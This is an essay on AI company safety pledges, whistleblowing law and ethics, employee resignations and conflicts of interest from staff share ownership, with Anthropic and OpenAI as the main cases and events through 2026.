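Many people inside the companies agree that pausing alone is hard. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier companies wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. Their statement is good evidence that pausing alone puts a company at a disadvantage, but it can still reduce the risk. Rivals also do not always race ahead. OpenAI paused some of its training in August and September 2026.

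A company worried about being the only one to stop could make a conditional promise, such as to pause within a week if OpenAI and Google DeepMind paused. Anthropic's new policy moves in this direction, but Anthropic itself judges whether its competitors are safe enough. Rivals could rely on the promise more easily if it named them, specified the evidence required and let an outside body decide whether they had met the conditions.

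### When changed circumstances are an excuse

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates considers a man who has borrowed weapons from a friend who then goes mad and asks for them back. Returning them would be wrong despite the man's promise to do so, and the friend would have agreed when he was sane. If a pause really would put the public in greater danger, Anthropic would have a similar excuse for not pausing, because it made its promise for the public's protection.

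Courts also excuse people when something that both sides took for granted disappears. In 1863 English judges released the owners of a music hall from a contract to hire it out, because it had burned down. Courts are much less forgiving about ordinary business risks. Under American commercial law, a rise in the market price generally doesn't release a seller who agreed to a fixed price, because a fixed price is meant to cover that risk.

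Competition was a risk of this second kind. Anthropic considered it when making the commitment. In a footnote to the 2023 policy, it wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable, and that it was taking this position to avoid a "race to the bottom". It also considered the cost of a pause and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one.

The difficulty of the safeguards is an even weaker excuse, because the pledge already covered it. The company warned in 2023 that higher levels might need research breakthroughs, and it promised to pause if it could not meet them.

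The political change is a better excuse. Anthropic had hoped that by the time models reached the higher levels, governments would see the danger and help with safeguards that no company could manage alone. This was a reasonable hope in 2023, when the British and American governments were both pressing companies for safety commitments. The lack of that help justifies revising the most demanding security standards, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic could no longer promise to hold back a model that it could not control on its own.

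When someone relied on the pledge also matters. By May 2025 Anthropic had added a footnote allowing it to lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protections and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. A researcher who joined that summer had fair warning that one who joined in 2023 lacked. But the exception depended on what a rival was actually doing, and in February 2026 Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

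Changing the policy early was more honest than waiting until the policy was inconvenient and then breaking it. It also meant Anthropic gave up the commitment before it had to. The new version took effect the day the company announced it, so people who had relied on the old one had no time to respond. Six months' notice would have let recruits reconsider and legislators decide whether to replace the promise with a law.

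### What staff owe to people who relied on them

Employees can often vouch for a company's pledge more persuasively than the company can. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published "RSPs are pauses done right", an essay defending responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as a practical way to get AI companies to pause. An employee who makes that case sincerely has not lied if the company later changes its policy.

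People who vouched for a safety policy that has since changed owe something to those they persuaded. At a minimum, they should stop repeating the old claim and tell those people about the change. If they endorsed the company publicly, they should publish an update that also says whether they still think the company deserves support. If a friend moved to another country for a job at Anthropic partly because of a colleague's assurance, that colleague should tell the friend personally and give a frank opinion about whether to stay.

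Staff who joined because of the pledge also have to reconsider their reasons for working there. If they wrote down conditions for leaving, they should check them against the new policy. They can also reasonably ask executives what would now make the company stop. "We would use our judgement" is an honest answer, but it gives much less assurance than the promise did. The company owes these employees a fair chance to leave, because its promise helped recruit them.

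### OpenAI's computing pledge and the Seoul commitments

OpenAI's best-known pledge shows how much a promise's meaning depends on its wording. In July 2023 the company announced a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The announcement also invited researchers to apply, so it was plainly meant to influence recruits.

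OpenAI promised the safety team a fifth of the computing power it had in 2023, though many people remember the promise as a fifth of all its computing power. If OpenAI had 100 units in 2023 and 1,000 three years later, the promised 20 units would be only 2 per cent of the later total. The team reportedly did not receive even that share of the 2023 computing power, and OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024. A change in rivals' behaviour would be a poor excuse, because the promise concerned OpenAI's own computers and the company could have kept it whatever anyone else did.

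The commitments that sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 are closer to Anthropic's case. Each company promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in extreme cases, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. Making these promises together, in front of governments, should have eased each company's fear of being the only one to stop. But each company set its own thresholds and judged its own compliance, and the text set no penalty for breaking the promises. Anthropic's 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with the spirit of the Seoul text, although the company could argue that it remains free to decide which risks are intolerable.

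Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that, by July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Anyone can check this finding by comparing the old and new policies, so it depends less on the institute's opinions than its letter grades do. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for instance, lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

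### When a published framework becomes law

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, which makes some of these promises enforceable. A framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risks, secures its model weights and works with outside parties. According to Kodama and Chen, the company must also send the state summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

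The maximum fine per violation is only about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company with these duties, and it is trivial for the largest. A public finding that a company had broken its promises would probably hurt it more than the fine.

A larger gap in SB 53 is that a developer can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore requires a company to keep a promise only while that promise remains in its framework. If Anthropic's 2023 pledge had been in a framework under this law, the company could still have replaced it.

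Companies can also choose which promises to put in the legal document. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for this purpose. In a list of complaints that Mowshowitz reprints, Nathan Calvin called it weaker than the responsible scaling policy and objected that it contained nothing binding on internal use of models. Amodei defended both the framework and the rewritten policy as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a fair reason to keep technical details out of a legal document, but a weaker reason to leave out internal use, because a company's most dangerous models may be ones it never releases.

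The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has accused OpenAI of failing to follow its own framework. The group claims that OpenAI committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but did not do so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group made a similar complaint in February about an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied then that its framework was ambiguously worded and that the model did not need the safeguards in question. Vague wording helps a company in such a dispute, so a regulator should ask for clearer terms before a release.

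These are a campaign group's allegations, and only California's Attorney General can sue a company under SB 53. He sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in, but the caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that recent months had convinced him that work on preventing risks needed time to catch up with the models. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data.

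Anthropic's training delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that no security incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei still considered a complete halt to AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

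Nothing in the February policy appears to have required this delay. In April Anthropic had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Every company has that freedom, so the clarification gave no new assurance, but the delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes use it. The delay is also in tension with Kaplan's argument, because Anthropic held back alone and evidently thought that doing so served some purpose.

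Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run may have little effect on the pace of AI. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reported results from a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model's median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive two to three days later, a delay of about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks, although Lifland thought this slightly too low. The estimate is so small partly because Anthropic's other research continued.

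Lifland expected more from another measure that Amodei announced. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. According to the AI Futures model, keeping this up throughout the period of fastest progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Häggström (2026) was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85.

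Two or three days is a poor measure of the pretraining delay's value. If six weeks of work prevented the theft of a dangerous model, the benefit would far outweigh the postponement. But Amodei invited readers to judge the delay by its length when he called it "very substantial" in a race between companies rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders could judge it better if Anthropic published the standard it had set and promised not to begin training until an independent reviewer confirmed that the company had met it.

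## Confidentiality, whistleblowing and resignation

Almost everyone who joins a frontier AI company signs a confidentiality agreement. If they later come to think the company is endangering the public, they may have to choose between keeping the agreement and warning people.

### What employees owe in confidence

Employees would have good reasons to keep a company's secrets even without a contract. Details of how the company guards its model weights would help someone steal them, and a description of a gap in its biological-weapons filters would help someone trying to make such a weapon. Leaked training methods could help a careless rival catch up, which should especially concern anyone worried about a race between AI companies. Users' conversations are private. Colleagues also argue more freely in a safety review if they trust one another not to repeat the discussion to the press.

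A confidentiality agreement does not justify hiding a serious danger from everyone who could act on it. The public never agreed to the contract, so an employee and a company cannot sign away the public's interest in knowing. The ACM and NSPE codes also make narrow exceptions to confidentiality.

A non-disparagement agreement is much harder to defend than a confidentiality agreement, because it forbids present or former employees from criticising the company even if they reveal no secrets. An engineer who says "I left because I think the managers are reckless" tells rivals and thieves nothing useful. The agreement protects only the company's reputation, and the opinions of people who have worked there are some of the best evidence of whether it deserves that reputation.

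### De George and Davis on when to speak

The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known rules for whistleblowing in the early 1980s, when writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, quotes them. An engineer may go public about an unsafe product if:

1. the product will do serious and considerable harm;
2. the engineer has told their superiors; and
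3. the engineer, getting no satisfaction, has tried every channel inside the company, including the board.

The engineer has a duty to go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. the engineer has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the company is wrong; and
5. there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

The last two conditions are there because whistleblowers often lose their jobs and friends, and De George did not think anyone had to accept those losses for a warning that would change nothing.

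Michael Davis, who defended codes of ethics as agreements among engineers, thought De George's theory did not fit real whistleblowers. One of his examples was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who argued against the Challenger launch and later testified to a presidential commission about how managers had overruled the engineers. His testimony came too late to save the crew, yet he seems to have had a duty to give it. A defender of De George could answer that the testimony protected later crews.

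Davis's own theory, published in 1996, is that whistleblowing is mainly a way to avoid complicity. He argued that employees must reveal what they know if they learned it through their work, belong to the organisation voluntarily, and believe that it is doing something seriously wrong that their work will contribute to unless they speak. The belief must also be justified and true. Davis didn't require the disclosure to succeed.

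### A danger that is uncertain, secret and legal

Suppose a safety tester thinks an unreleased model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster that would kill 1,000 people. The expected loss is 20 lives (0.02 × 1,000), and 20 deaths at a chemical plant would be a scandal. But there is a 98 per cent chance that the disaster won't happen, and De George wrote about harm that a product *will* do.

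His other conditions are even harder to meet. The best evidence is in internal transcripts that the tester may not take out of the building, and impartial experts who read them might well disagree. Publicity might not prevent the harm either, since a rival could release a similar model a few months later. So the tester would almost never have a duty to go public. Going public might not even become permissible before the release, because an appeal to the board could take too long.

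Davis's theory applies only if the company is doing wrong, and when no law forbids the release, insiders and critics dispute whether it is wrong. If the race-to-the-top argument is sound, the tester may not be complicit in any wrong. Under the theory, the tester could also have a weaker duty to speak than an engineer who trains the model, even though the tester may have better evidence. The engineer contributes directly to the danger, whereas the tester who found it may be reducing it.

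Both theories would work better if the evidence an employee needs depended on whom they tell. A mistaken confidential report to a regulator does little damage, so the employee should need only good reason to think that the danger deserves investigation. Going to the press, however, could reveal details that help an attacker or frighten people for nothing. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) likewise describes disclosure through the media as raising the most ethical questions. An employee should usually go to the press only if the evidence is strong and the authorities have failed to act, or if there is no time to wait for them.

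That rule needs an authority with the power and knowledge to investigate. In 2024 OpenAI's staff had hardly any such place to go.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would handle AGI responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and those who refused could lose the company equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade signers to mention that it existed, so the public could not tell whether former staff were silent because they were content or because they had signed.

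Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he had nearly $2 million at stake, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. The news site Vox reported on the agreements that May. Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed the documents allowed it. Within days the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released most of them from the non-disparagement terms.

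Altman's defence leaves out much of the harm, because a threat can keep people quiet even if nobody carries it out. OpenAI also backed down because of bad publicity, not a court order. Kokotajlo could not have known when he refused that this would happen, and few employees could afford to take the same risk.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo, William Saunders and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, while many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

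1. Make no agreement that forbids criticism of the company over risks, and do not punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. Create an anonymous way to report concerns about risk to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with the right expertise.
3. Let staff raise such concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Do not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

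The fourth principle is the most contentious because it would leave individual employees to judge when the other channels had failed, and an employee who judged badly could publish something dangerous. But the signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if their company had one. This gives a company that dislikes the fourth principle a good reason to adopt the second, which calls for such a process.

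### What companies allow now

Anthropic also had non-disparagement terms. In July 2024, after outsiders pressed the company about them, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that they had been standard in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, which makes them far less coercive than OpenAI's, but some were unclear about whether signers could mention them. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic was removing the terms and would not enforce old ones against anyone who raised a safety concern. That October, Anthropic promised in its responsible scaling policy that no non-disparagement clause would stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly or from revealing that the clause existed.

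The same month, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that included an anonymous hotline. So both companies came much closer to meeting the first principle and somewhat closer to meeting the second, but neither promised anything like the fourth.

The rules on what current employees may say in public are less clear. Carlsmith needs Anthropic's approval to publish about his work there, but not to write about AI in general. The three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026 asked the company to tell staff plainly how they may deal with outsiders, which suggests its rules were still vague.

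It is also hard to tell when a company has punished someone for speaking. Sayidali and colleagues recount that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot establish who is right, but other employees might still conclude that it is safer to keep quiet.

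### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53 gives some employees much more protection than they had in 2024. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee is protected when reporting that a company has broken the law, including SB 53 itself, but only a "covered employee" is protected when reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That plainly includes the safety tester. It might also include security staff, but the courts have yet to settle how far it extends. The danger must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime without meaningful human oversight,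 or escapes control.

The law, as FindLaw reproduces it, protects covered employees who go to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate, but it does not list the press or the public. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and normally share reports with their directors every quarter.

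An employee who sues for retaliation only has to show that their report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee even without the report. These rules are unlikely to help in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's safety executive, because concerns about child safety probably fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk.

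SB 53 also gives no protection to contractors and third-party evaluators, although companies rely on both for safety tests. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating, but up to $1 million for other breaches. LawAI also points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a warning if nobody has broken the law, so an employee could take a serious personal risk and see nothing happen. Critics interviewed for *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) blamed late amendments for narrowing the group of people the law protects.

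The European Union protects a wider group. Koivula and Koch explain that its whistleblower directive covers contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees. Since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly applied to breaches of the AI Act. People can report inside the company or to the authorities and, in some circumstances, such as an urgent danger or a risk of retaliation, to the public. The EU's AI Office also has a confidential reporting tool. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports that the office should normally tell a whistleblower within three months what it has done.

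The main limit is that the report has to concern a breach of EU law, and the AI Act largely excludes research on models not yet on the market. An American employee can send the AI Office a tip, but that would probably not stop a company in San Francisco from firing them. According to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*, Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, compared the situation to that of American regulators, who accept tips from abroad but have limited power to protect the people who send them.

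The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. The bill was still in committee in June 2026, with no action since its introduction, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. A list of AI bills by the law firm Steptoe (2026) shows it had not passed by early August.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) discusses a bill that would protect current and former employees and contractors, whatever their job, who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The bill would also stop companies from using confidentiality agreements against them. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the bill's reference to a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger, because a company could point to any token response and argue that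 the employee was not protected.

The table applies these rules to six possible reports. The EU column assumes that the person works somewhere the directive applies.

| Who reports what | California now | European Union now | US bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety tester tells the authorities that a model could help someone make a biological weapon | Yes, with reasonable cause | Only if it involves a breach of EU law | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
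| An engineer who trains models reports the same danger | Probably not | Only if it involves a breach of EU law | Yes, on the same condition |
| Any employee reports that the company broke its published safety framework | Yes | Only if this also breached EU law | Probably not, because the breach is of state law |
| A contractor reports a dangerous model | Probably not | Only if it involves a breach of EU law | Yes, on the same condition |
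| A third-party evaluator's employee reports that a company misstated their results | No | Possibly | Probably not |
| A safety tester gives the evidence to a journalist | No | Sometimes | No |

An engineer outside the safety team may be able to get around the gap in California's law, because SB 53 forbids large developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a company announces that no test found a dangerous ability, but the engineer has seen a test that did. The engineer could report the false statement, even though they could not safely report the danger itself.

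Congress might also weaken these protections. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a House discussion draft from the same week published by Rep. Obernolte's office, has its own whistleblower section. Employees could gain or lose protection, depending on how that section compares with California's rules.

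### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, so his job was much more like the engineer's in the table than the safety tester's. He announced his resignation from Anthropic on the social network X shortly after 5 p.m. in California on Tuesday 8 September 2026, when it was already Wednesday in Europe. This time comes from the post's identification number, in which X encodes the time of posting. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) also gives the day as Tuesday, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) incorrectly gives Monday.

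Coxon wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, not fake. He also did not think private companies should make such a decision alone.

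He revealed no secret document and accused nobody of a particular offence. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would have to cut corners later. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, also reported that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before any of his equity there vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI. Giving up money is good evidence that he was sincere, but little evidence that his forecast is right.

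Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the same evening that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees are more concerned. He also wrote that researchers have no reliable way of aligning AI systems, only methods that can "nudge" them towards better behaviour.

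These replies were better evidence than the original post that the fear was widespread, because Hubinger and Marks were senior staff. A researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic could easily be wrong about what senior staff believed. Hubinger and Marks could not confirm that the fear was justified, and agreement among colleagues who have heard the same arguments for years is weaker evidence than agreement among strangers. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, accepted that Coxon was acting in good faith but thought that many people at the leading companies, especially Anthropic, had lost touch with outside opinion. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, Lambert (2026) put the probability of complete extinction too low to be worth discussing, but took AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological risks seriously.

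The resignation had much larger effects than anyone seems to have expected. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Huamani, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. In *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, LaCasse cites a Semafor report that the resignation was the main motive for bipartisan Senate talks on an AI safety bill. Days later, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, so one effect of Coxon's resignation could be weaker state regulation.

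Coxon had help in achieving this. He had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, which is an ordinary way to publicise a resignation. Lambert also credits events earlier in the year, especially the Hugging Face break-in, with making the public ready to listen.

The resignation does not fit De George's rules well. Coxon had no documents that would convince an impartial observer, and there is no public account of him taking his concerns to the board. An internal appeal would have been odd anyway, because Anthropic's leaders already agreed that the danger was serious and had chosen to build AI regardless. Davis's theory explains the case better. Coxon's own work made models more capable, and he thought the whole enterprise was wrong, so he stopped taking part and said why. He disclosed an opinion and no secrets, so he revealed very little that Anthropic had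 a right to keep confidential.

California's whistleblower law would probably not have protected him. It is not clear that his job included handling safety incidents, his warning was general, and he made it on X. He could speak freely largely because he had already decided to leave the industry and because Anthropic had dropped the kind of agreement that OpenAI used in 2024.

### The departures of February 2026

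Coxon's post had a much greater effect than earlier resignations by people with closer knowledge of safety work. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes a week in February 2026 when researchers responsible for safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, wrote in a farewell letter that the world was in danger from several connected crises, and that it is hard to let one's values govern one's actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and wrote in the New York Times that its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT could lead the company to exploit what users had confided to the chatbot.

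Sharma was more senior than Coxon, but Sharma's letter did not identify a decision that anyone could investigate or reverse. Hitzig identified one and explained clearly how it would cause harm. Hitzig's disclosure was therefore more useful to a regulator, even though it attracted far less attention than a warning of extinction.

The difference in attention is poor evidence of whose warning was more accurate. In February, no AI company had yet disclosed that its models had broken into a real organisation. Some serving colleagues also publicly agreed with Coxon within hours.

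### Leaving, staying or acting together

People who leave can speak more freely than those who stay, and are harder to accuse of protecting their salaries. But they also lose their access, so their knowledge soon goes out of date. The economist Albert Hirschman observed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to go, and that those who remain complain less. A company that lost everyone like Coxon might become easier to run and more dangerous. Leaving can also be very hard on the person who does it. Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity and his career in AI, and Lambert reports that people then attacked him over personal matters.

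Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs and could go on working on the problem they described. As current employees, they also spoke with an authority that they would soon have lost by leaving. But they were speaking about the technology and the industry more than about any particular decision by Anthropic, and the company's own leaders had voiced similar fears. A harder test would be whether a senior employee could publicly call a planned release unsafe and still work there a year later. Speaking out also makes it harder to justify staying, because someone who says that the company has no plan for preventing a catastrophe has to explain, in terms of their own work, why they are still helping it.

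Employees who act together run less risk, as Davis argued about engineers. The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,171 signatures from employees of frontier companies at one early count and over 200 more later. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote alongside his signature that the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that companies may need a way to coordinate. Each signatory could see that hundreds of others shared the worry, and knew that their managers could see it too.

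With so many signatories, the request had to be acceptable to nearly everyone. They asked the US government to help develop ways of pacing AI, but they set no deadline and did not ask any company to slow down. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic could therefore sign it without contradicting his statement five months earlier that nobody would benefit if his company stopped training models. The executives' signatures may be the most useful part. If one of their companies later lobbies against a workable system for slowing AI development, its staff can cite the signature of their own chief executive or chief scientist.

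Employees have far more collective power than they used in July. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and he returned within days. No group of that size has made a similar threat over a safety decision. Such a threat would be much harder to organise, because staff disagree about which models are too dangerous and many would lose a great deal of money if the company did badly. A smaller promise might be enough. The few dozen people who run a company's most important tests could agree to resign together if executives decided to release a model the testers had judged unsafe, and the company would find it very difficult to replace them before the launch.

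For a safety tester with evidence about a particular model, reporting it privately is a better first step than any of these public courses. A resignation post might reach millions of people who can do nothing about the model, and an open letter would take weeks to draft. In California, the tester can go to a manager, the company's anonymous channel and the Attorney General at the same time, because SB 53 does not require anyone to try the internal channels first. The tester should keep a dated record of what they reported and to whom, without copying files they have no right to take. If the company later punishes them, the record will help show that the report was one of the reasons.

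## Conflicts of interest and the independence of critics

People who hear a safety tester's warning, or a company's reassurance, will want to know what the speaker stands to gain or lose. A conflict of interest is a stake or relationship that could bias a judgement others rely on, whether or not it does. For example, a judge who owns shares in a company should step aside from that company's cases, even if she would have ruled fairly. Nobody has to show that the shares would have swayed her, and she might not know herself whether they would.

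Pointing out a conflict of interest doesn't accuse someone of dishonesty or refute their argument. If readers can check an argument for themselves, it matters little who pays the person making it. Conflicts matter most when outsiders have to take someone's word, as they do about tests on an unreleased model.

### The usual remedies

The least demanding remedy is disclosure, which means telling the people who rely on someone's judgement that the person has a conflict of interest. The person can also recuse themselves from a particular decision, or divest, which means giving up the stake altogether. Separation of roles means giving the decision to somebody who never had the stake.

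Disclosing a conflict of interest leaves it in place and can make its effects worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of a jar of coins, with advice from people who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the guess was high. When these advisers had to reveal their incentive, they gave even higher figures, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to offset the increase.

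Some conflicts of interest have no complete remedy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) said he was leaving the grant-maker partly to end confusion about his role in its funding decisions, though he stayed on its board for the time being. A reader asked whether the couple would turn their equity into cash. He replied that this was his wife's decision, that the shares carried important votes, and that he could not claim to be impartial even without the shares. He said he had a conflict "that isn't going away" and that readers would have to judge his arguments with that in mind. He later joined Anthropic.

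### Staff who own shares

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 each. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) valued staff share awards at an average of $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees. The typical employee probably has much less, because early staff tend to hold the most. The average also does not subtract taxes or the roughly $5.2 billion that staff would have to pay to exercise their options. More than a third of the shares had not yet vested.

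Most of this wealth still depends on the company. Dina (2026) reported in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* that staff could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*, an earlier sale raised less than the $6 billion investors wanted because many employees preferred to keep their shares.

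The effect of owning shares on a release decision depends on how much a person owns and how much their opinion counts. Suppose a delay would cut the share price by 10 per cent. The expected cost of objecting is then 10 per cent of the value of the person's shares, multiplied by how much the objection raises the chance of a delay. The holdings below are invented.

| Who objects | Shares | Value at $83 | Loss if the release is delayed | Increase in the chance of delay | Expected loss |
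|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safety researcher among many | 50,000 | $4.15 million | $415,000 | 5 points | $20,750 |
| A tester whose verdict carries great weight | 50,000 | $4.15 million | $415,000 | 40 points | $166,000 |
| An executive who makes the decision | 20 million | $1.66 billion | $166 million | 100 points | $166 million |

Many people would give up $20,750 to avoid contributing to a disaster. The executive has a far larger conflict of interest and also makes the final decision. Critics who question safety researchers about their shares would therefore often do better to question executives.

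A delay might not lower the share price. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent at the opening when it announced in November that it had postponed training its next model, according to Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). A rise of that size would add $290,500 to the researcher's $4.15 million. One morning's trading is weak evidence, though, and investors may have liked a six-week delay much more than they would like an indefinite one. The price also moves a great deal for other reasons. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) reports that it fell from $111.50 in the first trade to $81.91 five days later. Staff can't safely assume either that caution will cost them money or that a long halt will make them richer.

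The listing has also created a risk of insider trading for safety staff. A tester who discovers a serious danger in an unannounced model may know something that would move the share price, and selling shares before the public finds out could be illegal. Staff who want to reduce their stake should sell on a schedule fixed in advance, which American law allows.

### Whether the money changes anyone's judgement

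When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, a reader asked why he was comfortable taking equity. Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real, but that he also valued the money, for donations and for his own security and freedom. He decided to accept the equity for now and reconsider if his influence or the situation changed. He added that if safety staff alone refused equity, and so earned much less than colleagues who make models more capable, fewer good researchers would choose safety.

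Another Anthropic employee said in the same discussion that the value of their shares had never noticeably affected them when they argued for something commercially costly. They thought friends, status and a secure job were much stronger sources of bias. They may well be right about friends, but failing to notice an influence is poor evidence that it is absent. In a 2010 study by Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman, people who played a company's auditor gave valuations that leaned towards their client, even when they were paid for accuracy.

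That employee had also made a binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity. The pledge removes a selfish motive, but the charities still receive more if the share price rises. Someone who thinks those donations will save many lives could care even more about the price than someone who wants the money for themselves.

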